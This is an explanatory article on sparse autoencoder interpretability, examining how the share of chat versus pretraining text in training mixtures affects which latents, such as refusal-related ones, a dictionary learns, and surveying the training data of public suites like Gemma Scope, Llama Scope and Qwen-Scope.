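# Chat versus pretraining text in sparse autoencoder training mixtures

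## Dictionaries, chat models and the two kinds of text

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that rewrites a language model's internal state as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set called a dictionary. Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside neural networks, train these autoencoders in the hope that each direction will match a single concept, such as legal language or a request for something dangerous. The autoencoder learns from the internal states the language model produces as it reads text, so the directions it finds depend on the text as well as the model. Several large public collections of dictionaries were trained on pretraining text (web pages, books, code and similar documents). Many of their users want to study chat assistants, which work with chat text (user requests and the replies to them).

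### Activations and how an autoencoder rebuilds them

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it keeps a vector, a list of numbers that each layer updates in turn. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this vector the residual stream. Each layer reads the vector through a linear projection and adds its output back, so at any depth the vector equals the token's initial embedding plus the outputs of all the layers so far. It has hundreds of entries in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. A residual-stream activation is the vector's value at one token and one layer, so a document of 1,000 tokens yields 1,000 activations per layer.

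The individual entries of such a vector rarely mean anything on their own. One proposed reason is superposition, the idea that a model represents more concepts than it has dimensions by giving each concept a direction and letting the directions overlap. The overlap does little harm as long as few concepts are active at once. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) reasoned in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* that one could then recover the directions by looking for a set of them in which every activation can be rebuilt from only a few.

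An autoencoder does this in two steps. Given an activation $x$ with $n$ entries, the encoder computes a list of $M$ non-negative numbers $f(x)$, and the decoder turns that list back into an approximation $\hat{x}$ of the original:

$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f(x) + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Training adjusts the matrices $W$ and the offsets $b$. The decoder is a weighted sum, $\hat{x} = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_i f_i(x)\,d_i$, where $d_i$ is the $i$-th column of $W_{\text{dec}}$. Each $i$ is one latent, with an activation value $f_i(x)$ and a direction $d_i$. In *Gemma Scope*, Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) chose the word "latent" to distinguish what the autoencoder learned from the "features", or concepts, that the language model is supposed to contain. In *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) keep both the word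 and the equations.

The number of latents, $M$, is the dictionary's width, and it usually far exceeds $n$. For example, He, Shu and colleagues (2024) fitted dictionaries of about 32,000 and 128,000 latents to activations with 4,096 entries in *Llama Scope*. Cunningham and colleagues describe one latent that activates on apostrophes. Removing it from the model's activations mainly lowers the score of a following "s", as in "let's".

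The function $\sigma$ keeps most of the latents at zero. Three versions are common:

- ReLU sets negative values to zero and leaves positive ones alone.
- TopK keeps the $K$ largest values and sets the rest to zero.
- JumpReLU keeps a value only if it exceeds a threshold, which training sets separately for each latent.

Training then minimises a loss with two terms, averaged over a large collection of activations:

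$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda\, S(f(x))$$

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second, $S$, penalises activity, and the coefficient $\lambda$ sets its weight relative to the first. Ideally, $S$ would be the number of active latents, but that count jumps from one whole number to the next and so has no useful gradient. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual substitute for ReLU dictionaries, the sum of the activation values (the L1 norm). Because this penalty grows with every unit of activation, the autoencoder systematically underestimates how active its latents should be, an effect the paper calls shrinkage. JumpReLU training in Gemma Scope penalises the count itself and approximates the missing gradient. TopK needs no penalty, since $K$ already limits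 the count.

*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) defines the quality of a dictionary as the degree to which its directions line up with meaningful features. No term in this loss measures that, so training optimizes for it only indirectly, by reconstructing activations accurately using few active directions. Both accuracy and sparsity are averaged over whatever activations the training text produces.

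### From base model to chat model

A language model continues a sequence of tokens. *Chat templates*, a guide from the software company Hugging Face, describes two stages of training. Pretraining on a huge body of text produces a base model. Developers then often fine-tune the base model on data formatted as a series of messages, which produces a chat model. A conversation with a chat model is still a single sequence of tokens, in which fixed markers called control tokens show where each participant's turn starts and ends. The chat template is the layout that adds these tokens.

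Qwen, the model family of the Chinese company Alibaba, has a simple template. The request "Name a river in France." reaches a Qwen chat model in roughly this form, with everything the template supplies in bold:

> **turn opens** · **user** · **line break** · Name a river in France. · **turn closes** · **line break** · **turn opens** · **assistant** · **line break**

"Turn opens" and "turn closes" each stand for one special token that ordinary text does not produce. According to Qwen's *Key Concepts*, 151,643 of the 151,646 tokens in the vocabulary come from splitting up ordinary text. The other three are the two turn markers and a marker that Qwen places after each document during pretraining. The role names and line breaks in the chat template are ordinary tokens.

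The final tokens, from the second "turn opens" onward, are the generation prompt. Hugging Face warns that without it, a model may continue the user's message instead of answering it. These tokens are important for interpretability because the model processes them after reading the whole request and before writing any of the reply. For this reason, researchers often use them to measure the refusal direction, which is the difference between a chat model's mean activations on harmful and harmless requests.

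Templates vary even between chat models built from the same base model. Mistral-7B-Instruct and Zephyr-7B both derive from Mistral-7B but mark turns with different tokens. Researchers can also use templates with base models, although Qwen's documentation warns that its base models have not learned its template. In its refusal tests, *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) used a layout with special turn markers for the base versions of Gemma 2 9B and Qwen1.5 0.5B, and the plain labels "User:" and "Assistant:" for the base Llama 3.1 8B.

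### How researchers score a dictionary

Four numbers recur in this literature. L0 is the average number of latents active per token:

$$\text{L0} = \mathbb{E}_x \lVert f(x) \rVert_0$$

A low L0 means that a person has few latents to read for any one token. L0 is informative only alongside a measure of accuracy, because a dictionary can always improve its accuracy by using more active latents.

Explained variance is the share of the variation in activations that the dictionary rebuilds. With $\bar{x}$ for the mean activation,

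$$\text{EV} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - \bar{x} \rVert_2^2}$$

The fraction on the right is the fraction of variance unexplained, which Lieberum et al. report. He et al. don't subtract the mean and divide by $\lVert x \rVert_2^2$ instead. Suppose activations have an average squared length of 100, of which 40 comes from the mean and 60 from variation around it, and the average squared error is 12. Subtracting the error fraction from one gives 80% under the first convention and 88% under the second. Percentages from different papers are therefore directly comparable only if the papers use the same convention.

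The other two numbers measure damage to the model's predictions. The researcher runs the language model on some text, replaces the activations at one layer with the dictionary's reconstructions, and lets the later layers continue from there. Let $\text{CE}$ be the cross-entropy loss, the standard measure of how badly a model predicts the next token. The loss increase is

$$\Delta = \text{CE}_{\text{dictionary}} - \text{CE}_{\text{original}}$$

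The share of loss recovered compares that increase with the damage from replacing the activations with zeros:

$$\text{Loss recovered} = 1 - \frac{\text{CE}_{\text{dictionary}} - \text{CE}_{\text{original}}}{\text{CE}_{\text{zero}} - \text{CE}_{\text{original}}}$$

Perfect reconstruction scores 100% and a dictionary that always outputs zero scores 0%. Some papers call the loss increase "delta LM loss" or "CE delta", and *Data Whitening Improves Sparse Autoencoder Learning* (2025) reports a "CE loss score" for how well reconstructions preserve the model's predictions.

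The percentage of loss recovered can make dictionaries of the residual stream look better than they are. All communication between earlier and later layers passes through that vector, so zeroing it raises the loss sharply and makes the denominator very large. If the original loss is 2, the loss with zeros is 12 and the loss with the dictionary is 2.5, the dictionary recovers 95%. If the loss with the dictionary were 3, the increase would be twice as large, but the percentage would fall only to 90%. The raw increase in loss is the safer measure.

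Explained variance and loss increase can also give conflicting results, because explained variance depends on the size of the reconstruction error, while loss increase depends on how the error affects next-token prediction. A large error in a direction that hardly affects the prediction lowers explained variance but barely raises the loss.

All four are averages over some evaluation text, and the choice of that text is easy to overlook. *SAEBench* (2025), a widely used set of tests for dictionaries, computes L0 and loss recovered on 128-token stretches of OpenWebText, a collection of web pages. It leaves out the tokens that mark the beginning and end of a text, because some existing dictionaries were never trained on them. A good score on these two measures is evidence of how a dictionary performs on web pages, but little evidence of how it performs on conversations.

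### Model, text and template

Training a dictionary "for chat" involves three separate choices, which papers and their readers often conflate: whether the activations come from a base or a chat model, what text the model processes, and whether that text sits inside the chat template. Even pretraining documents can go into the template, with an encyclopedia article or a piece of code in place of the user's request.

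*SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, a 2024 post on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, cautions against this confusion. It mainly compares dictionaries from the same model on different texts, whereas an earlier study by the same group compared dictionaries from different models on the same text. The texts are the Pile (a public pretraining collection) and LMSYS-Chat-1M (a large set of real conversations with chatbots), and the models are the base and chat versions of Qwen1.5 0.5B. All the text, including the Pile, is put in Qwen's template, so the presence or absence of turn markers cannot explain a difference between the dictionaries.

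The table places the main dictionaries by these choices.

| Model supplying activations | Text | Without chat template | In chat template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | Pretraining | Lieberum and colleagues, main release; He and colleagues; McDougall and colleagues, base-model release | *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, Pile |
| Base | Chat | none | *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, LMSYS-Chat-1M |
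| Chat | Pretraining | the earlier study by the same group | Lieberum and colleagues, chat-model release; *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, Pile |
| Chat | Chat | none | *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, LMSYS-Chat-1M; McDougall and colleagues, chat-model release |

The table does not show who wrote the replies in chat text or which tokens researchers kept, and both vary. LMSYS-Chat-1M contains answers from many different models, whereas McDougall and colleagues took users' prompts from public collections and had the Gemma model under study write its own replies, known as rollouts. Prompts to a chat model normally go into its template, which is why they appear in the last column. For their chat-model dictionaries, Lieberum and colleagues dropped the control tokens that open the user's turn, which are identical in every document and have unusually large activations.

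A dictionary can be tested on a different model and different text from those used in training. He et al. trained dictionaries on a base model reading SlimPajama, a pretraining mixture, then tested them on a chat model reading conversations from the WildChat collection. If a dictionary does badly in such a test, the change of model, the change of text, or both could be the cause.

### What a pretraining dictionary might lack

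A dictionary trained on pretraining text may or may not have latents for assistant behaviors such as refusal. It might contain a latent that is active when a chat model is about to decline a request and mostly inactive otherwise, which would be useful. It might instead reconstruct the same activation from dozens of latents for other matters. The reconstruction would then be fine, but a researcher who inspected the latents would learn very little about refusal. Or the relevant part of the activation might end up in the error, $x - \hat{x}$, where no latent represents it.

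Average scores don't distinguish these cases well. In Qwen's template the generation prompt is three tokens long, which is 1% of the activations in a 300-token conversation. If those activations vary about as much as the others, a dictionary that reconstructed only the mean for them would lose about one percentage point of explained variance. A researcher could easily attribute that drop to noise. To find out whether the latents exist, a researcher has to look for them directly, at the tokens where the assistant's behaviour takes shape.

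## How the text mixture decides which latents are learned

Training pushes the dictionary towards the lowest average loss over the training text. A refusal latent reduces the loss only on tokens where refusal-related activations occur, so how much it lowers the average depends on how common those tokens are.

### The loss on a mixture

Let $p$ be the chat share, the fraction of training tokens that come from chat text. The rest come from pretraining text. With $\mathcal{L}(x)$ for the loss on a single activation (squared error plus sparsity penalty), training minimises

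$$\mathcal{L}_p = p\;\mathbb{E}_{\text{chat}}[\mathcal{L}(x)] + (1-p)\;\mathbb{E}_{\text{pre}}[\mathcal{L}(x)]$$

Now take one direction $i$ in the model's activations. Suppose it is present on a share $q_i^{\text{chat}}$ of chat tokens and $q_i^{\text{pre}}$ of pretraining tokens, and that a dictionary without a latent for it pays an extra loss $\ell_i$ each time it appears. The direction then adds $p\,q_i^{\text{chat}}\ell_i$ to the first term and $(1-p)\,q_i^{\text{pre}}\ell_i$ to the second. The total is $q_i\,\ell_i$, where

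$$q_i = p\,q_i^{\text{chat}} + (1-p)\,q_i^{\text{pre}}$$

This $q_i$ is the direction's effective frequency, and in this calculation the mixture affects the direction only through $q_i$. The formula assumes that each appearance of the direction adds the same amount to the loss in both kinds of text. If the direction is typically larger in conversations, chat text has more influence than its share of tokens suggests.

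### Which directions get a latent

A dictionary has a fixed number of latents, and a language model probably has many more directions than that. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, treat training as a problem of sharing out the latents. They assume that each latent serves a single concept and that different concepts occupy orthogonal parts of the activation space. The expected loss is then a sum over concepts,

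$$\sum_i q_i\,L_i(n_i), \qquad \sum_i n_i = M$$

where $n_i$ is the number of latents for concept $i$, $L_i(n_i)$ is the loss that remains when it has that many, and $M$ is the width.

In the simplest case, every concept is a single direction, either absent or present at size 1. Each appearance of a concept adds 1 to the loss if the concept has no latent, and only the sparsity penalty $\lambda$ if it has one. The best dictionary gives one latent to each of the $M$ most frequent concepts and none to the others.

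Latents go to directions that are both frequent and large. If direction $i$ is present on a fraction $q_i$ of tokens, with length $s_i$, and the penalty is $\lambda$ per active latent, then a latent for it lowers the loss by $q_i(s_i^2 - \lambda)$ per token on average. When $\lambda$ is small, a direction twice as large gives about the same reduction at a quarter of the frequency. If $s_i^2$ is below $\lambda$, a latent for the direction raises the loss, however common the direction is.

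As Michaud et al. acknowledge, real activations violate both assumptions because concepts overlap and latents often respond to more than one concept. The ranking by frequency and size is therefore an approximation.

### An invented example

Suppose a chat model has an internal state that occurs on 1 in 2,000 chat tokens and 1 in 10 million pretraining tokens, and a researcher trains a dictionary on 400 million tokens. These numbers are made up for illustration.

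| Chat share | Expected occurrences | Effective frequency |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 40 | 1 in 10 million |
| 1% | about 2,000 | 1 in 196,000 |
| 10% | about 20,000 | 1 in 20,000 |
| 50% | about 100,000 | 1 in 4,000 |
| 100% | 200,000 | 1 in 2,000 |

Raising the chat share from zero to 1% makes the assistant state about fifty times as common, while raising it from 10% to 100% makes it only ten times as common. A direction found only in pretraining text loses a tenth of its occurrences when the chat share rises from zero to 10%. A modest amount of chat text can therefore move assistant states far up the ranking, displacing pretraining directions that were barely frequent enough to get a latent.

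### What happens to a direction without a latent

Latents for other concepts can capture part of the direction if they are slightly aligned with it, and the rest stays in the reconstruction error.

Suppose $m$ latents have mutually orthogonal directions, and each has cosine similarity $c$ to the missing direction. The best combination of them captures a share $mc^2$ of the missing direction's squared length. With 32 latents at $c = 0.15$, that share is $32 \times 0.0225 = 0.72$. One latent at $c = 0.85$ reconstructs the direction equally well, since $0.85^2 \approx 0.72$. The refusal direction in a small Qwen chat model shows a similar pattern. More than 32 latents from a Pile-trained dictionary are needed to reconstruct it better than one latent from a chat-trained dictionary does.

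Orthogonality makes spreading look easier than it usually is. If every pair of the $m$ latents has cosine similarity $r$, the captured share falls to

$$\frac{mc^2}{1 + (m-1)\,r}$$

With $r = 0.05$, the same 32 latents capture only 28%, and adding more of them could not raise this above 45%. The rest goes into the error.

Spreading the direction across 32 latents also incurs 32 times the sparsity penalty of using one. But this penalty applies only on tokens where the direction is present, so it has the same weight $q_i$ as the error. If the direction is rare in the training text, reducing either the penalty or the error does little to lower the training loss.

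A missing direction can also contaminate the latents that do exist. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, trained an autoencoder with a single latent on artificial activations containing two orthogonal directions. The outcome depended on how the two occurred together:

- When they occurred independently, the latent learned the first direction correctly. The decoder's constant offset $b_{\text{dec}}$ absorbed the second at a size of 0.2, which was exactly its frequency.
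- When the second occurred only alongside the first, the latent became a mixture. Its cosine similarity to the second direction was about a quarter of its similarity to the first.
- When the second was less likely in the presence of the first, the latent took on a negative amount of it.

A latent can mix two directions because the squared error is lower when it reconstructs both imperfectly than when it reconstructs one perfectly. A stronger sparsity penalty removed this mixing only for some positively correlated directions that could also occur separately.

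To look for this effect in a real model, Chanin and colleagues added 64 latents to dictionaries of Gemma 2 2B, continued training, and measured how far the old latents moved along the new latents' directions. The movement shrank as width increased from 128 to 65,536 latents but never reached zero. In one case they added a single latent, which came to respond to stylesheet links in web pages. The old latent that changed most responded to the "rel" attribute, which these links use.

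For assistant states, this kind of blending is probably a greater problem in a mixture with a little chat text than in pure pretraining text. A state present on 1 in 10 million tokens contributes almost nothing to the average squared error, so blending it into another latent would barely reduce that error. At 1 in 20,000, blending could reduce the error more. If the state still has no latent of its own, a general latent for harmful subjects might absorb some of it.

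The same concept can also have different directions in two sources of data. *Same Concept, Different Directions* (2026) analyses dictionaries trained jointly on images and text. A dictionary can reconstruct both accurately without using one latent for a concept's image and text directions, and if it is wide enough, each direction can have its own latent. If there are fewer latents than directions, some directions have to share a latent. The same could happen with chat and pretraining text if a chat model represented, say, a dangerous chemical differently in a user's request and in an encyclopedia article, although the paper doesn't test that case.

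### Evidence that frequency predicts latents

The best direct evidence comes from *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), in which Templeton, Conerly and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic trained three dictionaries on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a chat model. The dictionaries had about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents. To check whether a particular concept had a latent, the researchers gave the model a short prompt, took the five most active latents on the last token, had Claude describe each one, and asked a person whether any description was specific to that concept.

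They did this for chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, with 100 to 200 concepts in each group, and counted how often each name appeared in a stand-in for the dictionary's training data. Elements that appeared often almost always had a latent, while those that were rare or absent did not. Larger dictionaries had latents for rarer concepts, and the frequency needed for a concept to have a latent was similar across the four groups.

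A concept had an even chance of getting a latent when its frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of working latents, meaning those active at least occasionally. At the end of training, about 2% of the smallest dictionary's latents, 35% of the middle one's and 65% of the largest one's were dead, meaning that they did not activate on a sample of 10 million tokens. The largest therefore had only about 12 million working latents. After Templeton and colleagues rescaled frequency by each dictionary's number of working latents, the curves for all three dictionaries nearly coincided.

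The counts are rough, since a search for "lead" also finds the verb. A more serious problem is that the dictionary's training text closely resembled Sonnet's pretraining data. A rare element might lack a latent because it seldom appeared in the dictionary's training text, or because Sonnet never formed a clear direction for it. Only the first explanation implies that a different mixture would help.

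*SAE Training Dataset Influence in Feature Matching* reports an experiment that separates the two by keeping the language model, GPT-2 small, fixed and changing only the text. Two latents match if their decoder directions are similar enough. Between dictionaries trained on different collections, only 6% to 29% of latents matched, with 6% for synthetic children's stories and RedPajama, a broad pretraining collection, and 29% for RedPajama and the Pile. When only the random starting values changed, about 55% matched at the same width. When the sparsity or the type of autoencoder changed, between 33% and 60% matched. Changing the text made a larger difference than any other change, even between two collections meant to cover text in general. However, none of the collections was chat text, and GPT-2 small is tiny by current standards.

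*Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) notes that a dictionary trained on general text can learn latents for what is common there and miss concepts that matter in a specialised field. In *Resurrecting the Salmon*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025) trained dictionaries for Gemma 2 on about 50 million tokens of medical questions and answers. These dictionaries explained roughly 15% to 20% more variance than comparable Gemma Scope dictionaries. They had latents for infectious mononucleosis and taste sensations, whereas examples from Gemma Scope on the same subject matter included latents for the word "often" and the articles "a" and "an".

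O'Neill and his co-authors also tried to predict each dictionary's error from the original activation with a linear map. Such a map can find directions that remain in the error because the dictionary lacks latents for them. The medical dictionaries left less linearly predictable error than Gemma Scope did. This fits the idea that general training leaves specialised directions in the error, but the two sets of dictionaries differed in more than their text, since Gemma Scope was trained separately with its own data budget.

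### When width can replace chat text

If the rule from Claude 3 Sonnet applies to assistant states, a state has a good chance of getting a latent when the number of working latents is at least about $1/q_i$. The invented state above would need around 10 million working latents with pretraining text alone, but only 20,000 with 10% chat text. A dictionary with 32,768 working latents would need a chat share of about 6%, and one with 131,072 would need about 1.5%. As long as chat text supplies nearly all of the state's occurrences, doubling the number of working latents halves the chat share needed.

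The rule is based on names of things, whose occurrences are easy to count, and nobody has shown that it holds for states such as being about to refuse. Even if it does, a wider autoencoder can substitute for chat text only under certain conditions.

If a state never occurs in the pretraining text ($q_i^{\text{pre}} = 0$), even a wider dictionary will never learn it from that text. This may be true of states tied to control tokens, which ordinary documents don't contain. Putting pretraining documents into the chat template adds the tokens but few of the requests that a model would refuse.

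A dictionary needs enough text as well as enough width, and more text doesn't make up for too little width. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) trained a dictionary of about 2.1 million latents on 136 billion tokens of pretraining documents, using activations from the base version of OpenAI's GPT-4o. A state that occurs once in 10 million tokens would appear about 13,600 times in that much text, which is plenty to learn from. By the Sonnet rule, it would still be too rare for a dictionary of that width, because millions of more common directions would come before it.

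Lastly, the added latents must go to new concepts. Most of the latents in Templeton and colleagues' largest dictionary were inactive. Michaud and colleagues describe how latents can also be wasted on concepts that vary continuously. The time of day, for example, might form a circle in the activation space. In their experiments, autoencoders lowered the loss on a circle by covering it with dozens of latents, each active on a small arc. If adding latents to a common concept of this kind keeps reducing the loss, training may use them there instead of on rare concepts. In one simulation with a single such concept, a dictionary with 100 million latents represented only about 3 million concepts. Michaud and colleagues don't settle whether this happens in real models. When the points also varied in distance from the centre, the benefit of extra latents levelled off early, so the problem may be small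 in practice.

### Amount and repetition of text

Chat text is scarcer than web text, so a researcher may want to use the same conversations several times. This raises $p$, because $p$ counts every presentation of an activation during training, but it doesn't add any new states.

Koriagin, Balagansky and Gavrilov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data*, studied this trade-off between fresh and repeated activations. If activations were independent, a state with frequency $q$ would be absent from a set of $U$ distinct activations with probability $(1-q)^U$, and repeating the set would not add it. Koriagin et al. trained dictionaries for Llama 3.1 8B on web text from the FineWeb collection. For each total training length, they varied the number of distinct activations, from a small set repeated 128 times to a set with no repetition.

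Explained variance rose quickly with the number of distinct activations and then levelled off. In runs of 1.28 billion tokens, a dictionary of about 16,000 latents came within half a percentage point of its best score with 20 million distinct activations, each repeated 64 times. Each doubling of the dictionary's width roughly doubled the number of distinct activations needed to come that close, up to 160 million for about 128,000 latents. Very small sets of activations gave worse results however often they were repeated. In runs of 128 million tokens, the smallest dictionary reached 58% explained variance with 1 million distinct activations and 64% with no repetition.

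Koriagin and colleagues also trained separate dictionaries on mathematical text and on Python code, and tested each on held-out text of its own kind. At a width of about 32,000, the mathematical dictionary needed 80 million distinct activations and the Python dictionary needed 40 million. The main results come from single runs. The researchers did not train any dictionary on chat text or on a mixture, so the work bears on how much chat text a developer needs to collect, but not on the best value of $p$.

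Explained variance is a weak guide even to how much data is needed to learn rare states. Among 20 million pretraining activations, the invented state would occur twice on average and would be missing about 14% of the time, even though explained variance would have levelled off. Twenty million chat activations would contain it about 10,000 times, so a fairly small set of conversations, repeated, might be enough for a state that is common in chat. Real occurrences cluster within conversations, so the number of different conversations matters as well as the number of tokens.

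Latents need more training data to stabilize than reconstruction does. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) compared dictionaries trained on 5 million to 50 million web-text activations with a reference trained on 500 million. Even the dictionaries trained on 5 million activations reconstructed nearly as well as the reference. But in one type of dictionary for Gemma 2 2B, only 2% of latents closely matched a reference latent at 5 million activations, and 29% at 50 million. Some mismatch would remain with any amount of data, because the latents also depend on the random starting values. A researcher who wants to interpret a particular refusal latent still has good reason to use more chat text than reconstruction alone requires.

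Ghosh and colleagues also tested a different way of selecting activations. Random selection keeps each direction's frequency the same on average. Their method repeatedly picked activations far from those already chosen, which favours unusual ones and so changes the effective frequencies without new text. Random selection gave better reconstruction, but their method gave latents that were easier for a language model to describe in 79% of matched comparisons. A developer could in principle use such a method to make rare assistant states more common in training, but this study used only web text.

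### When the text is too narrow

Training only on chat text makes assistant states as common as possible. But chat text may contain fewer distinct directions than a broad collection does, which can leave extra latents, and the loss still rewards using them.

A dictionary can use latents for splitting, in which several specialised latents replace a general one. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives the usual example of a punctuation latent that splits into latents for commas, full stops and question marks. The sparsity penalty encourages this. A dictionary with one latent for punctuation and another for commas needs two active latents on every comma. If the comma latent's direction includes what all punctuation has in common, one is enough, which lowers the penalty by $\lambda$ on every comma. This small reduction in the loss can justify a latent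 when representing a new direction would not reduce the loss more. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) accordingly links splitting to dictionaries that are large relative to the number of dimensions in which the activations actually vary.

The splitting of latents in wider dictionaries is well documented. Templeton and colleagues found one San Francisco latent in their smallest dictionary, two in the next and eleven in the largest. Narrowing the text at a fixed width should have a similar effect, since it also leaves more latents available for each concept, but the evidence for this is indirect. O'Neill and colleagues argue, however, that training on a single field reduces fragmentation. Their main measurements cover reconstruction, the quality of latents' descriptions and the structure of the error, but not how many latents share a concept.

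In a dictionary trained only on chat text, feature splitting could produce separate latents for refusing requests about weapons, drugs and malware, but none for refusal in general. A researcher who switched off the weapons latent might see the model answer questions about weapons but still refuse requests about drugs and malware.

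## What Gemma Scope, Llama Scope and later suites were trained on

Few of the large public suites risk being too narrow in this way, because their developers used no chat text or added it only at the end. A suite is a collection of dictionaries that share a training recipe and usually cover many layers of one or more models. The recipe specifies what text the developers run through the model, whether they wrap it in a chat template, and which activations they discard before training.

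### Pretraining text on base models

Lieberum and colleagues trained the main Gemma Scope suite on Gemma 2's activations, using text from the pretraining distribution of its predecessor, Gemma 1. They trained dictionaries with about 16,000 latents on 4 billion tokens, those with about a million on 16 billion, and the rest on 8 billion. The suite covers every layer of the 2B and 9B models and three layers of the 27B model.

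Changing the text mixture at this scale takes a lot of compute and storage. The activations for 8 billion tokens take up about 100 tebibytes for a single layer and site of Gemma 2 9B, and the Gemma Scope project wrote about 20 pebibytes to disk in total. A developer who wanted to compare several mixtures at full scale would have to generate new activations for each one.

The make-up of the training text may have affected the results. Lieberum and colleagues tested the dictionaries on different parts of the Pile and found that loss increased most on Europarl, a multilingual collection, and least on a set of formulaic mathematics problems. They suspect that loss rose so much on Europarl because the Gemma 1 text is mostly English. English conversations are much closer to that text than Europarl is, so any similar increase on chat text should be smaller.

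Llama Scope (He et al.) sampled its training text from SlimPajama, an open collection, and kept the proportions of its subsets: two web collections (CommonCrawl and C4), code from GitHub, books, scientific papers and StackExchange. The mixture therefore has no dedicated chat set. StackExchange's questions and answers come closest to chat, but people wrote the answers for a public forum, and they contain no turn markers. Llama Scope also cut every document off at 1,024 tokens, so the dictionaries were not trained on activations from later in a text, and many conversations with several turns are longer than that.

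Such a corpus probably contains a little chat text, since web pages sometimes quote conversations with chatbots. Nobody outside Google can count these conversations in a proprietary distribution like Gemma 1's. The model receives them as ordinary text, not as turns in its own chat template.

Two later suites also use pretraining text for base models. McDougall and colleagues trained Gemma Scope 2 on text from the pretraining distribution of Gemma 3, the family it covers. This removed the mismatch in the original Gemma Scope, which used Gemma 1 text with Gemma 2 activations. For *Qwen-Scope* (2026), a team at Alibaba trained dictionaries for every layer of seven Qwen models, six of them base models, on a sample of the company's in-house pretraining data. These dictionaries have about 32,000 to 128,000 latents.

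These suites also differ in the activations they exclude. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) notes that Gemma Scope, Gemma Scope 2 and Llama Scope leave out start, end and padding tokens. The Qwen-Scope team instead filtered out activations of extreme length at any position. In Qwen3 1.7B and 8B, most of these belonged to the first token of a sequence. The team did not specify the cut-off, so the 2026 paper tried 5, 10 and 20 times the median length when evaluating the dictionaries.

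The filter could matter when applying a Qwen-Scope dictionary to conversations. If the turn marker at the start of Qwen's template has an activation as large as those the team removed, the dictionary has never learned to reconstruct anything like it. Later markers may not have such large activations, but they are also missing from training data made up of plain documents.

### Pretraining text on chat models

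The seventh model in Qwen-Scope is Qwen3.5 27B, a chat model. Its dictionaries have 81,920 latents and were trained on text from the same in-house pretraining data as the others. The team doesn't mention a chat template or conversations when describing the training. The code example on the dictionaries' model card runs the model on "The capital of France is" without a template.

The same card says that dictionaries from base models are also reasonable for studying later, post-trained versions "for most of the situations", but it gives no measurements to support this. If the advice is right, it would explain why the team trained dictionaries on only one chat model. Because of that choice, a user who wants to study refusal in, say, the chat version of Qwen3 8B has to rely on a dictionary trained on neither that model's activations nor any dedicated chat text.

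In *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) present Qwen3-Instruct SAE, a suite of sparse autoencoders for the chat versions of Qwen3 1.7B, 4B and 8B. They argue that chat models are more representative of how people use language models in practice. However, they trained the autoencoders on FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages, and they mention no chat template. They used 5 billion tokens for the 1.7B model, 7 billion for the 4B and 9 billion for the 8B, with dictionary widths of about 16,000 or 65,000.

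A dictionary trained on a chat model's activations on pretraining text can pick up any changes post-training made to how the model represents, for example, an encyclopedia article. It is much less likely to pick up what the model does only in conversation. In the earlier formula, changing the model can change which directions exist and how large they are, but $p$ stays at or near zero.

The published scores for this suite can't be used to detect any such gap, because He, Wang and colleagues measured reconstruction and loss on held-out text from FineWeb-Edu. The scores therefore cover a chat model processing educational web pages. They also found latents that raised refusal rates when added to the activations, which suggests that running pretraining text through a chat model can yield latents useful for steering refusal.

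Researchers who train a dictionary for one project often use pretraining text too. In *Triggering Chain-of-Thought via Latent Feature Interventions in Large Language Models*, He, Xiong and colleagues (2026) looked for latents that make a model reason step by step. They found no public dictionaries for the Qwen3 models they were studying, so they trained their own on a sample of the pretraining corpus of SmolLM2, a small open model. They cut the training documents into chunks of fixed length, but used Qwen's chat template when prompting the same models.

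Their description also shows how hard it can be to recover a training recipe from a paper. It gives the Qwen3 4B dictionary a width of 26,624, but the list of latents used in the experiments includes number 66,391 for that model, so at least one figure must be wrong.

### Pretraining documents inside a chat template

Lieberum and colleagues also released dictionaries for the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, at three layers and two widths. They trained the narrower ones, with about 16,000 latents, on 4 billion tokens, and the wider ones, with about 131,000, on 8 billion. The documents came from the same source as the main suite's. The researchers added the control tokens that open a user's turn before each document and the tokens that open the model's reply after it. They left the tokens that open the user's turn out of training.

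These dictionaries were trained on web pages and code placed in the user turn of a chat model's template, with no request or comment added. The text stops where the model would begin to answer, so the data contain no replies. This is not chat data, even though it uses a chat model and its template.

The template does give the dictionary examples of the opening of a reply, which plain documents lack. If the documents averaged 1,000 tokens, 4 billion tokens would include about 4 million of these openings. That is ample for learning the control tokens and general states such as being about to answer. It may also be enough for learning common reactions to a pasted document, such as getting ready to summarise it.

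Refusal is different because it depends on what the user wants. As an invented example, suppose the model would refuse 1 document in 10,000 but 1 real request in 100, and that a conversation averages 400 tokens. The 4 million documents would contain 400 refusals at the start of the reply. The same number of tokens of real conversation would contain 10 million requests and 100,000 refusals. States that arise while the model is writing, such as apologising or offering a safer alternative, would appear in the conversations but never in the documents.

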